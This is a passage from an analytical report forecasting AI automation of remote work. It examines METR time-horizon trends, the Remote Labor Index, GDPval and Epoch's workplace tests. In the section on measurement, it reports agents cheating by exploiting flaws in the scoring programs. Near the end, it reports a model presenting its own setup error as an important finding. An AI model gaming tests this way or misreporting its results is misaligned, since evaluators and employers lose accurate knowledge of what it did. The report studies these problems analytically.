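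Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, makes it even harder to compare training runs. The regularities that made compute look like a good predictor came mostly from models learning to predict text or classify images. A FLOP used to practise long software projects may teach a model more about doing a job than one used to predict text, or less, because the model can work for hours and learn only whether it succeeded. Effective compute puts both kinds of training on one scale. The GATE paper acknowledges a related problem, that a single scale can't separate improvements that achieve existing abilities with less compute from those that create new abilities. The combination of mostly short training with some long tasks is close to what Kokotajlo proposed in 2023, but it is still unknown how much long-task training a model needs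 to do a remote job.

The method is most useful today for judging how long effective compute can keep growing at its current pace. If AI companies can increase it tenfold each year for another three years, they will explore three more orders of magnitude of possible requirements, and each one after that will probably take longer. A forecaster who thinks the requirement probably lies within that range should put substantial probability on the next few years and spread the rest thinly over the decades after. This reasoning supports an uneven distribution, but it doesn't establish how much probability belongs in the early years.

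Forecasters have increasingly based their estimates on what AI systems can already do. About a year after the dialogue, Cotra explained that her timelines had become much shorter mainly because AI agents had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. The AI Futures Project still projects effective compute in its model, but it now uses the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

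## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, publishes the measurements behind the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. It sets software tasks for people and for AI agents (language models that can run commands and use tools on their own), then estimates how long a task can be before an agent fails half the time. The chart of the results has become one of the best-known arguments for short timelines. People who share it often imply or say that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, but METR itself claims much less.

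### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program can score the result. Each must also be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix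 may expose a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR first times people on the tasks. It pays contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

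An agent then attempts each task six times. (In earlier measurements it was around eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.) METR fits a logistic curve to the results, plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which works out at h × (1/4)^(1/b).

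Time horizons at 50% and 80% success can be far apart, so a forecast depends heavily on the success rate a job demands. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held for much shorter tasks, the model would be 98% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute, though this extrapolation is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend.

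A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. It found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer might therefore be able to depend on a model for some long tasks but not others.

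### From four minutes to more than sixteen hours

The table shows METR's 50% horizons for some leading models. The dates are release dates, except in the last two rows, which give the dates of METR's reports.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
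| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No robust figure |

METR revised its estimates twice in early 2026. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 50 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The earlier Claude figure appears in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the method. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The rows up to Claude Opus 4.5 show the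 January values, so the later ones are probably a little high.

Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on where the trend line starts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. On the newer task set, METR found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since the start of 2024. Many forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

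The March correction hardly affects this choice. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled roughly eight times in the two years of the fast trend, so the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

Part of the apparent speed-up may be an artifact of measuring AI ability by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy range around 2024, just when the fast trend began. But this can't explain all of the speed-up,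 because the horizon also grew quickly well beyond that range. It increased twelvefold in just under a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three months.

AI's task horizon grew faster in early 2026 than the 2019–2025 trend predicted. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early that year. Extending the trend gave a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and the forecaster raised this to 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace. A month later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

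*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast growth in task length will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing budgets. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the budgets themselves.

METR's task set makes it hard to tell whether that slowdown has begun. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR also had measured human times for just five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

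METR published new measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than the old ones. It finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the slowdown had not clearly arrived by then, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

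### Turning a horizon into a date

To forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project first had to choose the time horizon such a system would need. It then used the trend to work out how much additional effective compute would produce that horizon, and used its model to project when a leading company would have that much.

As a rough conversion, if effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute, and nine doublings take 1,000 times as much. Limits on computing would therefore also limit the horizon trend. If effective compute only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 13 months instead of every four.

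In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier. The group had previously assumed the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5, because METR's new task set showed a faster trend and the newest models continued it. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

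Kokotajlo's reason for the cut was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". When that model came out, its 80% horizon was only about an hour, yet it was already doing a great deal of programming for people, so requiring a three-year horizon looked excessive. The inference is reasonable, but it means that one of the forecast's main inputs rests on one person's impression of a model.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published forecast. It starts from an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 and assumes a 2,000-hour working year. Reaching a horizon of one working year takes log₂(2,000 / 3.1), or about 9.3 doublings.

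| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.7 | October 2027 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | June 2029 | May 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2029 | December 2029 | March 2032 |

If the required task length is one year, the choice between published doubling times moves the date by almost three years. Tripling the required length moves it by five to ten months. Kokotajlo's April changes show the same pattern. In this simple calculation, reducing the required length from three years to one year and the doubling time from 5.5 months to four months brings the date forward by about 23 months, and the faster doubling time accounts for roughly two-thirds of that.

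One advantage of starting from the 80% figure is that three hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, while estimating a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more depends on a handful of them. But a one-year horizon is 645 times longer than the starting point, and even METR's longest tasks are far shorter than a year.

With a four-month doubling time and a one-year requirement, the table gives June 2029, about a year later than Kokotajlo's April median. His date is earlier partly because his model lets growth accelerate.

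### If each doubling comes faster than the last

Some forecasters expect the length of tasks AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially. A person who can manage a one-week project still has a lot to learn before managing a one-month project, but someone who can manage a ten-year project could probably manage a twenty-year one. If the same is true of AI, later doublings need less new skill than earlier ones. An AI that could plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them as well as people do might keep up with them on tasks of any length, so its horizon would in effect be infinite.

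If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings to a one-year horizon take 25 months instead of 37, which moves the date from June 2029 to June 2028. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4 / 0.1 = 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. This small change to an assumption that nobody can yet check moves the date more than choosing a three-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon does.

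For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the growth in task length much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also saw no levelling off that would justify fitting a curve with a ceiling. This is good evidence about the past few years, but it can't exclude a gentle upward bend, because over a short period the 10% case above looks much like an ordinary exponential with a somewhat shorter doubling time.

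By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had itself become less happy with the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend, and it is unclear what finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder.

The second, more basic doubt is whether any number on METR's scale would mark the point where a company could do without its engineers. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success. Engineers also decide what to build, remember why an earlier design failed and argue with colleagues about it. An agent could keep improving at long, well-defined tasks without learning to do those things. The required horizon could also be shorter than a year, because much of what an engineer does in twelve months consists of separate jobs lasting a day or a week,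 and METR wouldn't count their sum as a year-long task.

The group responded by adding two more ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which is mildly reassuring, although the same few people chose the inputs.

### How much the measurements can bear

The horizons also depend on how METR timed the human contractors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis allowing for error in those times. METR averages only the successful attempts, which understates the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. Accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either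 direction.

Doubling times were much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the slope of the line stays the same. The slope could be biased, however, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors. Those tasks would then appear shorter than they are, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

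An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting level is tolerable for a forecast, because it amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the doubling time is four months.

Cheating is a bigger problem for these measurements. Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches its runs for cheating and has people review the suspicious ones. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its result depended on how METR treated those runs. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

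The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate. An employer would prefer the lowest figure, because a worker who fakes the result hasn't done the job. But the model might have been able to legitimately complete some of the tasks it cheated on, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Excluding the runs with cheating could skew the estimate if agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, because the remaining tasks would be easier.

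METR's record of models is also incomplete, because it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Real work inside AI companies

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, which METR acknowledges. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which code can pass even if a colleague would reject it.

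METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff rated them. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised by the results. Models are probably weak at such tasks partly because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as it often can in coding and maths. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, for example, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

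In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam compares METR's trend with the success rates that AI companies have begun to publish for agents on their own researchers' tasks. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR's trend, extended to the newest models using their scores on a general index of AI capability, implies task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

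Part of this gap depends on whose time is measured. METR's contractors are new to each task, and METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as taking a new hire two hours. Someone who knows the project might need less time, by some estimates as little as a tenth. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. If the gap stayed constant, even a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam makes the stronger claim that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

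OpenAI's figures support him on the 80% horizon but much less clearly on the 50% horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16.

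Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of task lengths used here. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about setting the requirement at 80%, as Kokotajlo did. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates on METR's tasks, but they may not in a real research organisation, where an agent can get much better at long tasks and still keep failing some short ones because it lacks context. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models.

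Naam concludes from these figures that forecasters should stop relying on benchmarks now that real data exist. The AI Futures Project had said in April that METR's trend was flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. No AI company had then published monthly success rates of this kind. The current series is less than a year old and comes from one company, so it is better for correcting the level of a forecast than for replacing the long-run trend.

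### From coding to remote work

The Automated Coder milestone covers only one occupation, so to forecast when AI can do remote work in general, a forecaster must also estimate how far other kinds of work lag behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

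If AI's horizon for some kind of office work is 100 times shorter than for coding, and both double every four months, office work is 6.6 doublings behind. It will reach any given length a little over two years after coding does. With a 1,000-fold gap, the delay is more than three years. If the office-work horizon doubles only every seven months, the delays are longer and the gap keeps growing. The date when AI can do 99% of remote jobs depends on the slowest of these trends, whereas METR's headline figure tracks one of the fastest.

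Time horizons also leave out much of what makes an employee useful. The accountant from earlier in the report knows which client always sends receipts late and which one is probably hiding a second business. METR's tasks exclude that sort of knowledge so that the comparison between people and agents is fair, and they involve no clients or colleagues. Task length may not be the right measure of difficulty for other work, and time horizons fit the results on freelance projects poorly.

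In the AI Futures Project's model, AI automates coding first and then speeds up the research that produces the remaining abilities, up to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so the model doesn't extrapolate a horizon for every occupation. In April, its medians for that milestone and for the Automated Coder both moved about a year and a half earlier. A forecaster could accept METR's trend in full but doubt that faster coding would speed up research much, and so expect most remote jobs to last well beyond the dates in the table.

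## Tests on paid remote work

Researchers can also test AI on other kinds of remote work by giving it projects that clients have already paid people to do. The best-known such test is the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans and web games, created by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic has since published a score of 41.3% for a newer model.

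### What the Index contains

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote projects. They bought samples of the freelancers' past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding most of the 550 submissions and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The professionals themselves reported nearly all these times and prices.

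Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. A minor flaw doesn't count against the AI if the professional's version has a similar one. In the first round, the average comparison took about 11 minutes.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because nearly every submission failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of submissions would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more reassuring. They re-examined every submission that the evaluators had passed, and they re-judged 50 of the failed ones and found none that should have passed. Both checks will become harder as AI improves and its errors become less obvious, because a judge can spot a corrupt file in seconds but may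 need hours to find a wrong measurement.

The Index leaves out projects that require interacting with the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. It also leaves out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators can't inspect in a web browser. These rules removed whole categories, including customer service, recruitment and digital marketing. The final projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include a lot of design, video and audio. None of the 23 is accounting, so even a perfect score would show little about whether AI could replace the accountant described earlier.

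These exclusions bias the score in both directions. Work that involves clients and colleagues is probably harder for AI than work that comes with a complete brief, so leaving it out raises the score. But the researchers also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and that lowers the score. The automation rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do.

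### One project, from brief to verdict

In one of the projects, the client wants three designs for an apartment's bathroom, with a wall-hung toilet in a marked position, and six furniture layouts for the whole apartment. The client supplies a scanned property plan, site photographs and some extra measurements. The plan is metric, but the client wants the furniture layouts in feet and inches.

For each bathroom design, the client wants at least three photorealistic images, a sheet showing the materials, and the 3D model used to make the images. Each furniture layout needs a floor plan. The designer must then choose one layout and draw separate plans for its lighting, electrical outlets, toilet installation and floor finishes. The client also wants the original scan redrawn to scale in design software. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for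 Epoch AI, put the professional's time at 22 hours.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published attempts at paid remote work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Each agent could use a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending them back for revision until it was satisfied or the money ran out.

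Fable 5 produced the best floor plan and 3D model of the three. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. A judge would have to open the model to discover this, and a client who looked only at the picture might not find out until a builder needed the model.

Even Fable 5's work was not good enough for a client to accept as finished, so the project adds nothing to its automation rate. The rate gives no partial credit, although a human designer might have saved several hours by starting from Fable 5's floor plan.

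### The rise from 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent in the first round, a commercial product called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so Manus earned 1.2% of the money. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupt or unusable files in 18% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house that changed appearance between views. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

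By February 2026 the best score was still about 4%. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of 240 projects. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That early rate means 35 passes, so Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all 22 missing projects.

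The agents also had much better resources in July. In the first round, some had a default limit of one hour per project, and none could spend more than $30 (they spent $2.34 on average). By July they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where the project needed one, and the second agent's criticism. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

Some of the rise is therefore due to better conditions, but better models probably account for most of it. Brand and Burnham report that the Index's developers had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4%. In the July round, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with similar tools. Separating the two effects properly would require rerunning the 2025 models under the 2026 conditions.

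The larger budgets matter for replacing workers, because $150 is not far below the $200 median price of a human freelancer. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a person only if it fails. This saves money when

chance of success × freelancer's price > cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking it

If an AI attempt costs $50, checking it costs $30 and a freelancer charges $200, trying the AI first saves money on average only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. For a $633 project with the same AI and checking costs, a 13% success rate is enough. Clients might therefore start handing expensive projects to AI while its overall score is still low, and keep giving small ones to people for longer. Finding out whether they are doing so requires data on freelance hiring.

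Human judging is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, which was 2.9 and 2.3 times the human figures. It put the models in nearly the right order but greatly exaggerated the improvement, showing a rise from 3% to almost 19% when human evaluators found a rise to about 8%. An agent that can't use design software well enough to do a project often can't check one reliably either.

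### A newer score of 41.3%

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that it scored 41.3% on the Index in the company's published comparisons, against about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These percentages match 99, 51 and 50 passes out of 240, which suggests that the scores cover the whole Index.

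The 41.3% is a company's figure for its own product, so it needs confirmation. The Scale Labs *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard that has Fable 5 in first place lists none of these three models. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, keeps 230 of the projects private and runs the human evaluations, so its staff were probably involved in the test. Hinchcliffe credits Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety with the underlying data. A forecaster would also want to know the budget, the tools and who did the judging, because any of these could change the result a great deal.

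If the score holds up, the best result rose about tenfold in nine months, nearly fourfold between February and July and another 2.6-fold by November. Fable 5.2 may also be cheaper to use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price per unit of text than for Fable 5.1, but the cost of a project also depends on how much text the agent produces.

### Longer projects are not harder for AI

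When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Index's projects by how long the professional had worked, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. This conflicts with METR's method, which assumes that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. The models couldn't do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

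The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, so a forecaster can't conclude from METR's trend that AI will manage freelance work once its time horizon reaches 29 hours, the length of the average project. Length might still matter within one kind of work. A long animation might be harder than a short one, for example, and the mixture of projects could hide this. The best model in July had only 38 successes, which were too few to examine each category closely.

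### Extending the line

Hinchcliffe notes that the best score has doubled roughly every three months, and at that rate it would pass 100% in about March 2027. The score can't exceed 100%, so a logistic curve is more sensible than an exponential one. A logistic curve is S-shaped, and the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor every month. Scores would roughly follow this curve if agents improved steadily and most projects were moderately difficult, with a few very easy and a few very hard.

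A score of 2.5% corresponds to odds of 0.026, and a score of 15.8% to odds of 0.188. The odds grew about 7.3-fold in roughly eight months, or 28% a month. If they kept growing at that rate, the score would reach 50% in early 2027 and 99% in about August 2028. These dates are extrapolations, not forecasts, and the table shows how they change with the inputs.

| Scores used | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
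| 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026 | Early 2027 | August 2028 |
| The same, but with nine passes in the first round instead of six | March 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026 | December 2026 | May 2028 |
| 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026 | December 2026 | Early 2028 |

Three more passes in the first round would have delayed the 99% date by about seven months. Two scores also aren't enough to tell whether the curve has the right shape, because a logistic curve can pass through any two. A logistic curve that levels off at 60% fits the first two scores equally well but never reaches 99%. For November 2026, the ordinary curve gives 35% and the one with the 60% ceiling gives 32%, so they would have looked almost the same until now.

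Anthropic's 41.3% is above both, which is some evidence that the rapid rise was not a fluke of the July round. It is much weaker evidence about when the score might reach 99%, since that depends on the hardest projects, which no agent has yet passed. Even an AI as good as the professionals might never score 99%, because a second human professional, judged against the first one's work, would probably fail sometimes.

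### Why other tests gave much higher scores

Brand and Burnham compared the Index with two other tests of economically valuable work done on a computer, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents. In February 2026, the best scores were 4% on the Index, 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
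| Origin | Almost all real past projects | Experts devised them | Experts devised them and made them hard for AI |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Grading | People compare the AI's work with a professional's | People compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI checks the answer against a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Differences between models don't explain the gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on both the Index and APEX-Agents. Task length doesn't explain it either, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and its scores were well below GDPval's.

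The form of the output explains more. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for a medical-equipment customer in a spreadsheet, or to write a report on an insurance claim. AI systems are much better at producing text and office documents than at operating 3D-modelling software. GDPval also supplies the relevant files and little else, whereas an APEX-Agents task comes with a folder full of duplicates and files from unrelated projects. To value a company, for example, the agent first has to work out which documents are about that company.

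How developers chose the tasks also affects the scores. Mercor's reviewers used language models to make tasks harder, and the Index excluded content writing because AI was already good at it. OpenAI mainly screened out tasks that looked too simple. About 5% of GDPval tasks have also become easier over time because they ask for predictions about periods that are now over, so an agent with web access can look up what happened.

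GDPval's 74% includes ties. Judges preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to the expert's 60% of the time and rated the two equal another 14%. Work that equals the professional's also passes on the Index, so counting ties can't explain the difference between 74% and 4%.

A model's score can also change after its release. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter that diverted some harmless coding requests to a weaker model. Mercor found that, as a result, Fable 5 scored about ten points lower on a software benchmark than at its June launch. Its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. Employers get the model with its filters, so the lower score is the relevant one for software work.

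### A finished project and a job

Brand and Burnham argue that even near-perfect scores on all three tests would not show that AI could take over whole jobs. In these tests, as in METR's tasks, somebody has already turned the problem into a clear brief, and the agent works alone and submits one set of files. An employee usually has to ask questions, respond to criticism and keep several projects going at once. Brand and Burnham expect AI good enough to pass the tests to change jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time assigning and checking it.

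This objection is weaker for freelancing, where clients often send a stranger a brief and some files. Companies could also reorganise more of their work into such projects if AI made it cheap enough. But someone would still have to write the briefs, decide which projects are worth doing and take responsibility for the results, and those tasks are part of many remote jobs.

Epoch AI tested AI on work closer to an actual job by giving it tasks that Epoch's staff do, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

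One error shows why 65% can be far from enough. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the report might have believed it, so a manager would also need to check the experiment, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

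Epoch's standard is strict, since people also revise their colleagues' drafts. Epoch's tasks also reflect the needs of one small research organisation. Still, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard, including Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. But when Hong and colleagues asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it included so much information that the graphic was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer drew a simple chart.

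## Abilities that current systems may lack

Several forecasters think AI systems lack a few abilities that nearly every remote worker has and that benchmarks barely measure, including the ability to learn on the job. Epoch's designer, for example, learned the house style by working there, as new employees generally do. If an essential ability is missing and isn't improving, benchmark scores could rise for years before AI can replace many workers.

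### Learning on the job

The best-known version of the argument that language models can't learn on the job comes from the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (June 2025), who spent more than a hundred hours trying to use them to help produce his show. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and draft essays with him. These are short tasks that consist entirely of text, so they should suit the models well, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might do no better at first, but would notice what the audience likes, think about what went wrong and be far better after six months. The model doesn't improve from one transcript to the next.

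Patel doubted that longer instructions from users could replace practice. He compared relying on instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

Models adapt within a session. When Patel rewrote several paragraphs of an essay himself, the model's suggestions for the next one improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Coding agents work around this by summarising a long session and continuing from the summary. Patel saw one undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

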